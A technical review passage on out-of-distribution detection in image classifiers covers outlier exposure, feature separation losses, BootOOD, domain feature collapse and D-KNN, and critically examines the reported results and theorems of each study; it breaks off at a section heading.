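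Liu and Qin tested NCI on a ResNet-18 after 50 of 100 epochs and found an AUROC of 0.944 on house numbers, against 0.913 for maximum softmax, so the network had already collapsed enough for NCI to work. Another ResNet-18, fully trained with a different recipe, scored 0.908 on the same kind of images. Because the recipes differed, the lower score does not show that further collapse was harmful. NCI also improved from 0.913 to 0.976 on far novel inputs when the network was trained with Regmi and colleagues' feature normalization, but Liu and Qin did not measure how much that network had collapsed.

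The experiment by Masarczyk and colleagues comes closest to the required test. NECO improved as the features became more compressed, but the networks moved away from a full simplex. Ben Ammar and colleagues could have run a more direct test, because they saved their networks at regular intervals and measured collapse in each saved version, but they report NECO's detection results only for finished networks.

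## Training with outlier examples under collapse

Post-hoc detectors depend on where the network happens to place the features of novel inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and used dogs as novel inputs. The task did not require the network to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537. Training can instead push novel features away from the class means, but this requires outliers, training examples that belong to no known class.

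### Outlier exposure

The standard method comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They fine-tune a trained classifier to give every class the same probability on outliers, while known images keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The extra loss for an outlier is

L_OE = −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c

With three classes, probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 give a loss of 2.40, and equal probabilities give the minimum of 1.10.

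For the CIFAR networks, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web, and the test outliers came from other datasets. Training with outliers raised the average AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 0.893 to 0.978 with CIFAR-10 as the known data and from 0.731 to 0.879 with CIFAR-100.

Outlier exposure acts on the outputs and constrains the features only indirectly. In the earlier three-class example, an outlier gets exactly equal probabilities only if its feature is orthogonal to all the weight vectors, but a short feature is enough to make them nearly equal. An outlier with the feature (0.1, 0, 0) has a loss of 1.17, close to the minimum, although its feature points in the same direction as the first class mean.

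### The feature separation loss

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed something similar in a real network. After outlier exposure, the features of house numbers had moved away from the known clusters but still lay almost entirely in the same subspace. They therefore added a loss that pushes outlier features into the residual subspace:

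L_sep = (1/C) Σ_c |z · ŵ_c|

Here z is the outlier's feature and ŵ_c the weight vector of class c, both divided by their lengths. Neural collapse determines the target, because the weight vectors of a collapsed network span the same subspace as the class means. The loss therefore doesn't require a model of outlier features. Ben Ammar and colleagues had found that the average novel feature moves toward orthogonality to the class means even without training on outliers, whereas this loss acts on each outlier separately.

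In the three-class example, a feature aligned with the first class mean, (1, 0, 0), has cosines of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 with the weight vectors, so L_sep = (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.667. The orthogonal feature (0, 0, 1) has L_sep = 0. Shortening a feature does not change L_sep, so (0.1, 0, 0) also has a value of 0.667.

A second new term, the clustering loss, pulls each known feature toward the weight vector of its own class y and so strengthens collapse:

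L_clu = −z · ŵ_y

The full objective is the average of L_CE + αL_clu over known images plus the average of λL_OE + βL_sep over outliers. L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, α = β = 1 and λ = 0.5.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues used 300,000 images from the Tiny Images dataset as outliers. They took a Wide ResNet from epoch 99 of an ordinary 200-epoch training run and trained it for 50 more epochs, adding the separation and clustering losses only for the last 25. By then the known classes should have collapsed enough for the weight vectors to mark out their subspace. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned fully trained networks for five epochs with all the losses, using images from the larger ImageNet-21K as outliers.

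At test time, the detection score is the maximum softmax probability plus the average absolute cosine that defines L_sep. The cosine term is small because a feature at a class mean of a full simplex has an average absolute cosine of 2/C, which is 0.2 for ten classes and 0.02 for a hundred.

### How much the separation loss adds

The table gives average FPR95 and AUROC over five novel datasets (house numbers, textures and three sets of scenes). The first row is for maximum softmax probability on an ordinary network.

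| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 53.42%, 0.900 | 79.07%, 0.727 |
| Outlier exposure | 3.36%, 0.990 | 37.77%, 0.922 |
| With clustering loss | 3.62%, 0.990 | 39.91%, 0.912 |
| With separation loss | 2.65%, 0.990 | 33.30%, 0.934 |
| With both | 2.49%, 0.989 | 29.47%, 0.940 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary outlier exposure, but the two feature losses make a clear difference on CIFAR-100. Over five runs, they lowered average FPR95 from 36.29% to 29.50%, while the standard deviation for outlier exposure was about one percentage point. This reduction comes from the losses rather than the new score, since maximum softmax probability alone gives 29.96% on the same network. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 improved slightly but AUROC got slightly worse.

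The clustering loss made detection worse when used alone but improved it when combined with the separation loss. This suggests that tighter clusters of known classes help when something else keeps novel features away from them. The result also fits Ray's finding that CenterLoss, which only tightens clusters, may harm detection.

The direction in which outliers are pushed also matters. When Wu and colleagues replaced the cosines with ordinary distances, which pushed outliers away from the weight vectors but not into new dimensions, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 43.20%, worse than with outlier exposure alone. This version also changed the clustering loss, so the direction may not fully explain the worse result.

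However, their measurements complicate the explanation. For both known and unseen novel images, they measured how much of a feature lies outside the span of the weight vectors. The gap between the two kinds of image was 0.13 in the ordinary network, 0.42 after outlier exposure and 0.43 with the new losses, so the new losses barely increased the separation into different dimensions beyond that from outlier exposure. They increased the gap in cosine with the predicted class's weight vector more, from 0.47 to 0.75. The benefit may therefore come from novel features no longer lining up with any one class.

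The method also needs spare feature dimensions. On CIFAR-100, a narrower network with 64 dimensions, too few for the 100 classes, reduced FPR95 only from 46.41% to 44.26%, and AUROC hardly changed. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, FPR95 fell from 59.66% to 56.73% with ResNet-50, which has 2,048 dimensions, but only from 57.51% to 56.88% with ViT-B/16, which has 768. Accuracy did not drop in either ImageNet network.

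For novel inputs similar to the known data, the gains were small. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, FPR95 fell from 25.05% to 24.60%, but AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.949 to 0.946.

### BootOOD and outliers made from known features

In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) use no outside images. They argue that an outlier collection rarely matches what a network later encounters. They also consider orthogonality too strict for novel inputs that resemble known classes, since the features of such inputs may well lie between those of the known classes.

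BootOOD makes an outlier by mixing the features of two training images from different classes:

h_mix = t h_i + (1 − t) h_j

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. If the classes have collapsed to a simplex whose means all lie at distance m from the overall mean μ_G, then

‖h_mix − μ_G‖² = m² [1 − 2t(1 − t) C/(C − 1)]

A mixed feature is therefore always closer to μ_G than the class means are. A feature halfway between two class means is 0.5m from μ_G with three classes, 0.67m with ten and 0.70m with a hundred.

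This difference is useful only if the known features have nearly equal lengths, as they do under collapse. A length of 0.5 stands out if known lengths range from 0.8 to 1.2, but not if they range from 0.4 to 1.6. Wang and colleagues therefore train normally until collapse appears, after about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100, and record the typical distance of known features from the overall mean.

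They then add a small layer, the radius head, and choose several target distances from the overall mean, all shorter than the typical distance (four targets for CIFAR-100). They randomly assign one target to each mixed feature. One loss penalizes the difference between the feature's distance and its target, and another trains the head to identify the target. A third is the separation loss of Wu and colleagues. After training, they discard the head and detect novel inputs with feature length or another standard score.

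The derivation does not show that this will shorten the features of novel images. A mixed feature has no image of its own, so a loss can change it only by changing the two known features it came from. In the three-class example, the point halfway between two class means has a separation loss of 0.667, the same as a class mean, and the network can lower this only by disturbing the features of the known classes. The head also cannot learn to identify randomly assigned targets. The paper's equations scale each mixed feature to length one before applying these losses, which removes the shortening the argument relies on.

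### BootOOD's results on near and far inputs

The table compares maximum softmax probability on an ordinary ResNet-18 with BootOOD, using the score that Wang and colleagues chose for each dataset.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, near | 0.877 → 0.924 | 0.833 → 0.842 |
| FPR95, near | 53.5% → 31.3% | 54.8% → 53.2% |
| AUROC, far | 0.910 → 0.963 | 0.901 → 0.893 |
| FPR95, far | 31.4% → 33.1% | 35.4% → 33.1% |
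| Accuracy | 95.22% → 95.08% | 86.37% → 86.60% |

(BootOOD's far FPR95 is 33.13% for both datasets, which may be a copying error.)

With CIFAR-100 as the known data, BootOOD had a near AUROC of 0.831, compared with 0.816 for the largest logit, the best post-hoc detector in the comparison. Accuracy rose from 77.19% to 78.89%. BootOOD improves near detection on all three datasets with almost no loss of accuracy, but on ImageNet-200 the gain is small and far AUROC falls.

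Real outliers still worked better on CIFAR-10 in most respects. Ordinary outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 19.7% on near inputs and 11.4% on far ones, although its accuracy was lower, at 94.24%.

Feature length, the signal BootOOD is designed to create, was the best score only on CIFAR-10. On near inputs, its AUROC was 0.924 on CIFAR-10, 0.748 on ImageNet-200 and 0.431 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result means that novel images had longer features than known ones more often than not. The paper's plot for CIFAR-100 shows the opposite, a discrepancy the paper does not explain. Wang and colleagues used softmax entropy for CIFAR-100 and maximum softmax probability for ImageNet-200. They report choosing the scores on known validation images, but it is impossible to tell from known images alone which score detects novel ones best.

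The radius losses seem to help. Removing them on CIFAR-100 lowered AUROC by 4.2% and accuracy by 1.3%, whereas removing the separation loss lowered AUROC by only 0.7%. Length is a poor score for detecting novel inputs on that dataset, so the benefit probably comes from some other effect on the network.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method of Wu and colleagues and found a near-OOD AUROC of 0.891 on CIFAR-10. But their version had an accuracy of 86%, against about 95% in the original paper, so it probably does not represent the method fairly.

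### Whether outliers represent later novel inputs

Training with outliers helps in practice only if what the network learns from them carries over to other novel inputs. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) notes that the outliers can differ arbitrarily from real novel inputs. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that, because the outliers and the known images come from different datasets, a network may learn to tell the datasets apart instead of recognising unfamiliar content.

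Hendrycks and colleagues found that the choice of outliers affected whether a network learned to detect other kinds of novel input. A network trained on house numbers, with natural photographs as outliers, learned to detect emojis and street-sign letters. But when they used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected other novel inputs no better than before. They concluded that outliers should be real and diverse.

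The results in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the source of the outliers also matters when all of them are real photographs. Shen, Fang and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 with outliers from TinyImageNet. They took the results for ordinary outlier exposure from *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023), whose settings they followed. The table compares these FPR95 values with those from Wu and colleagues' own experiments, giving the value for outlier exposure alone first and the value with the feature losses added second.

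| Novel data | Outliers from Tiny Images | Outliers from TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 2.80% → 2.45% | 21.81% → 14.93% |
| Places365 | 9.55% → 7.40% | 44.86% → 21.20% |
| iSUN | 2.20% → 1.60% | 0.00% → 3.72% |

The source of the outliers may not explain the whole gap, because the experiments also differ in other ways, such as 10 epochs of fine-tuning instead of 50. With TinyImageNet outliers, outlier exposure detected every image in iSUN and in a resized version of LSUN, but missed 45% of those in Places365, although all three datasets show scenes. This pattern is still suspicious, because a network that had learned to recognise traces of image resizing would produce it.

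Shen and colleagues' own detector, RecOE, learns one subspace for known features and another for outliers, and scores an input by how much better the first one fits. In the ImageNet experiments, with outliers from ImageNet-21K, its FPR95 was 7.85% on iNaturalist but 55.08% on textures. The normalized Mahalanobis score, which uses no outliers, had an FPR95 of 50.15% on iNaturalist and 5.71% on textures. RecOE may do best on test images that resemble its training outliers, since ImageNet-21K contains many plants and the usual iNaturalist test images show plants.

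Shen and colleagues also tried a different outlier source, using 100 ImageNet classes as the known data and 800 others as outliers. RecOE did better than ordinary outlier exposure on FPR95 (63.57% against 69.17%) but worse on AUROC (0.808 against 0.858). In their main ImageNet experiment, it did better on both. They take the FPR95 result as a sign that RecOE does not depend solely on a diverse outlier set, but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee its performance on unseen kinds of novel input. The known classes changed along with the outliers, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the outlier source.

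In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best revealed one novel dataset. Detection with the Mahalanobis score improved on that dataset but got worse on textures and iNaturalist. Training a network against one set of outliers could similarly favour the directions that suit that set, and so give uneven results across novel inputs.

To handle the diversity of novel inputs, Wu and colleagues rely on the geometry of the known classes, which stays the same whatever the outliers are. This geometry determines where outlier features should go, but the network still has to learn from particular images which inputs to send there, and Wu and colleagues did not vary the source of those images. *Let OOD Feature Exploring Vast Predefined Classifiers* instead gives outliers many fixed directions of their own, to capture more of their variety. In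 Shen and colleagues' comparison, this approach had a lower FPR95 than Wu and colleagues' method on ImageNet (56.50% against 60.19%) but a higher one on CIFAR-10 (15.12% against 8.95%).

BootOOD avoids the mismatch between datasets but relies on the assumption that novel features lie between known classes. Wang and colleagues also tried generating outliers by shuffling instead of mixing. Shuffling tended to help more with far inputs than with near ones, so the choice of synthetic outliers also affects which novel inputs a network learns to detect.

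## Cases where detection fails: single-domain data and simple images

A detector can miss a novel input because the network gives it a feature indistinguishable from those of known inputs, which calls for different training or for features from earlier layers. It can also miss one because the feature differs but the score doesn't use the difference, which calls for a better score. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 report severe failures and attribute them to the features. Two of them concern networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue under a microscope, and one concerns very simple novel images, such as handwritten digits.

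### Testing whether information is lost

The easiest way to test whether the features can distinguish novel inputs is to apply a different score to them. If that score detects the novel inputs, the features contain the necessary information. If every available score fails, the result is ambiguous, because some untried score might succeed.

In a more direct test, Li and colleagues train a linear classifier to distinguish a trained network's features for known images from its features for novel ones. This "oracle" learns from labelled novel examples, which a real detector does not have, so they treat its AUROC on held-out images as the best that any score could achieve. On four ImageNet networks, the oracle still confused some known and novel images from the harder datasets.

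Their experiment with the most revealing feature directions helps explain why the Mahalanobis score falls short of the oracle. Selecting directions for each novel dataset raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap with the oracle. The features contained useful information, but irrelevant directions obscured it, and there is no way to tell which directions will be useful before novel inputs arrive.

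The oracle is not a true upper limit, because it is linear. In the three-class example, suppose all novel features lie at the origin, surrounded by the three known clusters. No linear classifier can achieve an AUROC above about 0.67, since at least one cluster always falls on the wrong side, yet feature length detects every novel input. A linear classifier can therefore prove that the information is present, but not that it is lost.

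### The domain feature collapse argument

A single-domain dataset contains one kind of image, such as microscope pictures of colon tissue. The tissue images share a staining method, a colour range and a magnification. These domain features distinguish tissue from a house number, but they do not help tell one type of tissue from another. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, the classes appear in varied settings, so cues such as sky or water also help with classification.

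Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that training on single-domain data inevitably discards domain features. They start from the information bottleneck, a theory in which a network minimizes

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here x is the image, z its feature, y its class and β a positive constant. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favors features that contain little information about the image, and the second favors features that contain information about the class.

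Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- An image consists of domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are statistically independent.
- The class features alone determine the class of every training image.
- The network always gives the same image the same feature, and that feature contains everything the image reveals about its class.
- Training finds a feature that minimizes the loss above.

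The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0. Features that contain the full class information differ only in the first term of the loss, which equals the entropy of z, the number of bits needed to describe it. The lowest possible value of this term is the entropy of the class label, and any information about x_d would raise the term above this minimum.

At this minimum, z depends only on the class, so all training images of a class have the same feature. The theorem therefore assumes the equivalent of complete variability collapse. Ordinary cross-entropy training does not explicitly penalize I(x; z), and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not compress this far.

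### A two-bit example

Suppose an input consists of two bits, c for the class and d for the domain. In training, both classes are equally common, but d is always 0. The table compares two networks.

| Input (c, d) | Seen in training | Network A: z = c | Network B: z = c + 2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | no | 1 | 3 |

The networks behave identically on the training data. Each feature has an entropy of one bit and zero mutual information with d, because d is constant there. Both therefore minimize the bottleneck loss. However, network A gives every novel input the same feature as a known input, while network B makes every novel input easy to detect.

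Training does not push a network to either keep or erase a bit that is constant across the training data. The theorem does not cover this case, because its proof considers only variables with nonzero entropy. For the theorem to apply, the domain features must vary within the domain, as the strength of a stain might. Even then, a network that ignores such variation could still respond strongly to an image with no stain.

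Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, prove a related result with the same gap. They bound how strongly a trained network's output can respond to an input variable that is irrelevant to the class. The bound is proportional to

ε / (p (b − a)²)

where ε is the training loss, b − a the width of the range over which the variable changes, and p its lowest probability density within that range. As the loss falls, the network must become insensitive to a varying background. But p is at most 1/(b − a), so the bound grows without limit as the range shrinks, and it places no restriction on a variable that never changes in training.

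Weight decay can remove a network's response to a bit that is constant in the training data. Suppose the bit d is 0 for every training input, and the network adds w·d to one entry of its feature vector. The training data then have no effect on w, so weight decay steadily shrinks it toward zero. An input with d = 1 becomes easier to detect if the scatter of the known inputs' features shrinks faster than w, and harder if it shrinks more slowly.

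### Partial loss of domain information

For networks that compress less than fully, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which relates information to unavoidable error. If known and novel domains are equally common, any rule that guesses the domain from z has an error rate e that satisfies

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(d; z)

where H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) and d is now the domain label. With 0.1 bits of information, the error rate is at least 32%, and with 0.5 bits it is at least 11%.

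This inequality uses a mixture of known and novel inputs, whereas the exact theorem uses only training data. In the two-bit example, both networks have I(d; z) = 0 on the training data. On an equal mixture of the two domains, I(d; z) is still zero for network A but is one bit for network B. The approximate version therefore shows how losing domain information harms detection, but not that training causes this loss.

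Under the inequality, good detection proves that a feature contains domain information, but poor detection doesn't show how much it contains, because the score may not use that information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not measure the mutual information directly.

### Single-domain experiments

The experiments used 11 single-domain datasets, including colon and kidney tissue, satellite images, food, playing cards and yoga poses. In each dataset, about a third of the classes were held out as in-domain novel inputs. Out-of-domain inputs came from eight other datasets, such as handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays. Each experiment was repeated with five choices of held-out classes.

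The table gives FPR95 for ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on each dataset. The last two rows use DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without class labels on a wide variety of images. The averages exclude the rock dataset, which the paper treats as an outlier.

| Detector | In-domain, average | Out-of-domain, average | Colon, out-of-domain | Kidney, out-of-domain | Food, out-of-domain |
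|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 61.8% | 38.9% | 53.0% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% | 70.7% | 79.2% | 62.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 62.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% | 12.5% | 3.8% | 52.1% |
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

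(FPR95 here appears to be the share of known images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of novel ones, the reverse of the usual definition. A follow-up paper by the same researchers defines it this way and reports nearly the same values for ordinary networks.)

On kidney tissue, the features clearly still contained the domain information. Maximum softmax had an FPR95 of 76.6% and an AUROC of 0.713, but the Mahalanobis score reached 3.8% and 0.992 on the same features. On colon tissue, the paper presents an FPR95 of 41.0% on chest X-rays as a sign that collapse also affects related medical domains. That figure is for the detector ReAct, and maximum softmax had an FPR95 of only 3.3% on the same images and features.

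The paper also misreports its leading example, giving an FPR95 of 53% for detecting handwritten digits with a network trained on medical images. In the detailed results, the value for digits is 38.2%, and 53.0% is the average over all eight out-of-domain datasets.

Poor detection of very different images is not specific to single-domain training either. Maximum softmax had an average out-of-domain AUROC of 0.874 on the single-domain networks. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, it had an AUROC of only 0.778 on far novel images when the known data were CIFAR-100. The test sets differed, but the comparison gives no sign that single-domain networks are unusually bad at detecting such images.

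The food results are more consistent with lost information, since every score did badly on the supervised features. A classifier trained to separate food features from those of other images would help test this, but the study does not include one.

Comparing DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning gives better evidence that training matters. With the same kind of nearest-neighbour score, out-of-domain FPR95 averaged 0.9% before fine-tuning and 25.4% afterwards, while in-domain FPR95 improved from 79.7% to 61.9%. Fine-tuning therefore made domain differences much harder to detect with this score. The Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 18.5% on the fine-tuned features, so some of the information about domain may have moved into directions with little variance.

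### Filtering by domain

The proposed remedy adds a second set of features, taken from a frozen DINOv2 model. A domain filter uses these features to compare each input with the training images, and rejects the input if its 50th-nearest neighbour is farther away than it is for 99% of training images. An ordinary detector then checks the remaining inputs using the supervised features.

The filter works well on out-of-domain inputs but has little effect on in-domain detection. On the rock dataset, it reduced FPR95 only from 61.8% to 52.5% because a few unusual training images, including one of a marble countertop, raised the rejection threshold. Moving the cut-off from the 99th to the 98th percentile reduced FPR95 to 27.9% but also rejected more known images.

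The filter's success shows that DINOv2 features contain domain information, but not that the supervised features lacked it, because the filter never uses them. The study does not measure neural collapse. Its results suggest that the choice of score is mostly responsible for the detection failures, with some evidence that fine-tuning weakens domain information.

### Teacher-Guided Training and effective rank

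*Beyond the Class Subspace*, by the same researchers, covers eight of these datasets and does measure the geometry of the features. Training concentrates the features in the few directions that separate classes and suppresses the rest, a problem the paper calls domain-sensitivity collapse.

They measure this with effective rank. If λ̂_i is the share of the total variance in direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i λ̂_i log λ̂_i)

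Two directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 2. If one has 98% of the variance and the other has 2%, the effective rank is 1.10. When C equally large classes have fully collapsed to a simplex, their features have an effective rank of C − 1.

Teacher-Guided Training tries to preserve more directions. The teacher is a frozen DINOv2 network. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's feature u, subtracts the average μ, and removes the part that lies in the span of the teacher's class means:

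u_dom = (I − P_cls)(u − μ)

The network being trained, the student, has an extra output g that predicts this remainder from its own feature h. The total loss is

cross-entropy + average of (1 − cos(g(h), u_dom))

The student therefore has to keep details that are unnecessary for classification. After training, the teacher and the extra output are no longer needed, so detection adds no overhead.

Subtracting the average removes everything that is the same in all training images, including whatever marks them all as tissue, so the teacher does not supply the constant bit of the earlier example. Only variation within the domain remains. Keeping this variation may make a student more sensitive to other domains, but the loss does not guarantee it.

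### Rank, detection and accuracy

The table shows ResNet-50 networks before and after adding the teacher. FPR95 values are for out-of-domain inputs.

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, maximum softmax | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 → 12.1 | 12.67% → 0.73% | 53.01% → 21.60% | 99.7% → 99.7% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 → 9.9 | 3.65% → 0.90% | 76.65% → 59.78% | 78.9% → 79.0% |
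| Satellite | 7 | 8.1 → 15.9 | 13.69% → 1.80% | 49.82% → 11.42% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 → 18.0 | 6.34% → 2.66% | 19.74% → 53.70% | 98.4% → 98.3% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 → 117.1 | 52.22% → 35.16% | 63.69% → 56.13% | 52.9% → 57.8% |
| Yoga | 4 | 4.5 → 47.0 | 30.17% → 31.69% | 34.76% → 36.05% | 84.8% → 80.7% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 → 64.9 | 14.49% → 17.93% | 34.74% → 34.98% | 90.0% → 92.4% |
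| Rock | 5 | 307.9 → 389.3 | 46.54% → 33.87% | 71.28% → 63.75% | 66.5% → 74.2% |

Detection with the Mahalanobis score improved on six of the eight datasets, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average gain in detection is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its main results give a fall in Mahalanobis FPR95 from 25.55% to 13.94%, or 11.6 points, but the values in the table average 22.5% and 15.6%, a fall of 6.9 points. In-domain detection also improved but remained poor, with an FPR95 of about 60% or higher.

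How much the teacher helps depends on the student. When the student was a DINOv2 network like the teacher, Mahalanobis FPR95 fell only slightly, from 22.30% to 21.46%. The researchers suggest that such a teacher adds little to what the student already has.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* states that larger gains in rank bring proportionally larger gains in detection, but the supporting figure shows only five datasets and omits yoga, where the effective rank rose tenfold and detection got slightly worse. Rank also does not predict which ordinary networks detect novel inputs well. The kidney network had the best Mahalanobis result with an effective rank of only 5.3, while the rock network had by far the highest rank and the second-worst result.

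The teacher may also help for reasons unrelated to rank. DINOv2 learned from far more images than the student, and accuracy rose by 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 on food. A student that learned the full teacher feature, including the class directions, would be a useful comparison.

### Loss of dimensions without lost information

Some of these networks were probably close to neural collapse. In the colon network, only 0.9% of the variance lay within classes, and the effective rank was 5.2, close to the 5 expected for a simplex of six classes. But a low rank need not mean neural collapse. The yoga network had a rank of 4.5 for four classes, yet 65% of its variance lay within classes, so the classes had not shrunk to points. "Loss of dimensions" therefore describes more of these networks than "neural collapse" does, and the study does not report the angle or self-duality measures needed to confirm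 full neural collapse.

According to the paper's theory, nearest-neighbour detection fails if both known and novel features have only small components in the residual subspace and are similar outside it. But even a small difference in the residual subspace can be enough for detection. Suppose all known features sit exactly at their class means and all novel ones lie 0.01 from a mean, in a residual direction. The nearest-neighbour distance is then 0 for every known input and 0.01 for every novel one, so detection is perfect.

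This example also contradicts the printed theorem, which here limits the gap between the two sets of scores to 4τ², where τ is the typical residual length. With τ = 0.01, the limit is 0.0004, but the actual gap is 0.01. The proof changes from τ to τ² partway through. Even a corrected limit would not imply failure, because detection depends on the gap relative to the spread of the known scores.

The measurements suggest that much of the information remained. In 38 of 40 tests on ordinary networks, novel inputs had more residual length on average than known ones, and detectors such as ViM use this difference. The evidence supports a widespread loss of dimensions in the known data, but it does not show that this loss, or neural collapse in particular, erased the difference between domains. Better detection after Teacher-Guided Training does not resolve whether it did, because the method changes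 the features.

### Why simple images might escape detection

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* describes a "Simplicity Paradox" in which detectors recognise novel images that differ subtly from the training data but miss plainly different ones, such as handwritten digits or noise. Its main example is a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. With the nearest-neighbour score, FPR95 on MNIST digits was 31.3%.

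The squared distance to a neighbour is the sum of a part in the principal subspace (the few directions with most of the variance) and a part in the residual subspace. A large principal part can therefore hide a small residual part.

Suppose known features typically lie 0.30 from their neighbours in the principal subspace and 0.01 in the residual subspace. A novel feature has the same principal distance but a residual distance of 0.05. Its total distance is 0.304, compared with 0.300 for a typical known feature. If the total distances of known features vary by about 0.05, this difference is too small to detect, even though the residual distance is five times its usual value.

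The paper attributes this imbalance to neural collapse. It measures the imbalance as the ratio of principal to residual variance, which was 28 for CIFAR-10 and 490 for CIFAR-100. But this ratio includes the variance between classes, which barely affects a nearest-neighbour score if a feature's neighbours belong to the same class. Under complete collapse, known features would lie at zero distance from their neighbours, so a residual distance of 0.05 would stand out. The masking in the example requires known features to remain scattered within the principal subspace, so it happens only when collapse is incomplete.

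### Separate scores for the two subspaces

The remedy, D-KNN, computes a nearest-neighbour distance in each subspace and puts the two on a common scale:

s̃ = (s − average of s) / standard deviation of s

The average and standard deviation come from training images. The final score is the mean of the two rescaled distances and is higher for novel inputs. If the residual distance of known features has a standard deviation of 0.002, the novel feature above has a rescaled residual distance of (0.05 − 0.01)/0.002 = 20. Its rescaled principal distance is about 0, so its final score is about 10. NECO and ViM also separate these subspaces, but combine them with the logits instead.

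According to a theorem in the paper, detection becomes perfect as the spread of known scores shrinks. The theorem assumes that the average novel score stays a fixed amount above the average known score, so it does not show that collapse preserves this gap. Like the theorem behind NECO, it concerns only the average novel input, and its proof bounds only false alarms.

The table gives FPR95 on MNIST and the average over all seven novel datasets in each experiment. Arrows show the change from nearest neighbours to D-KNN.

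| Network and known data | MNIST, D-KNN | MNIST, energy | Average, D-KNN | Average, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 24.2% → 2.1% | 0.1% | 30.3% → 17.5% | 23.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 31.3% → 2.3% | 0.01% | 36.8% → 26.7% | 50.6% |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 1.6% → 5.5% | 62.9% | 23.4% → 17.6% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 83.5% → 54.9% | 19.1% | 68.5% → 62.3% | 61.1% |

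D-KNN improved the average in every row, which is good evidence that treating the subspaces separately helps. The improvement was smaller on ImageNet, where the average fell from 57.1% to 54.6% (lower is better) and detection of textures got worse.

The paradox itself is much less consistent. With the nearest-neighbour score, digits were harder to detect than the average novel dataset only on ResNet-18. On DenseNet-101 they were the easiest to detect, and D-KNN made them harder. The CIFAR experiments include no novel inputs that closely resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-10 images for a CIFAR-100 network, so they do not test whether the same detectors can detect such inputs.

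The energy results also conflict with the proposed explanation. In a collapsed network, the energy score does not depend on the residual subspace. Yet on the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the energy score detected practically all the digits, so some evidence of novelty lay outside that subspace. The digits may have had short feature vectors. L2 normalization, which is part of the standard nearest-neighbour score, would have removed this difference in length.

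The noise results need a similar correction. The paper's abstract reports that AUROC under Gaussian noise rose from 0.797 to 0.949, but the lower value is for maximum softmax. The ordinary nearest-neighbour score already reached 0.934. The inputs treated as novel are noisy photographs of the known classes, so the test measures sensitivity to damaged images rather than to unfamiliar objects.

D-KNN and the energy score both work on unchanged features. Both succeeded on the Wide ResNet networks, which shows that the features still distinguished digits from known images and that the failure came from the nearest-neighbour score. The paper reports that variance was strongly concentrated but does not measure within-class collapse, so it does not establish that neural collapse caused the failure.

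## Comparisons across architectures, training methods and data types

Many of the effects described so far were observed in one or two networks, and some reverse when the network changes. D-KNN, for instance, made digits easier to detect on a Wide ResNet and harder on a DenseNet. Comparisons across many networks can show which findings hold more generally. But the networks compared usually differ in several ways, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about causes than an intervention on a single network.

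### Width, collapse and detection

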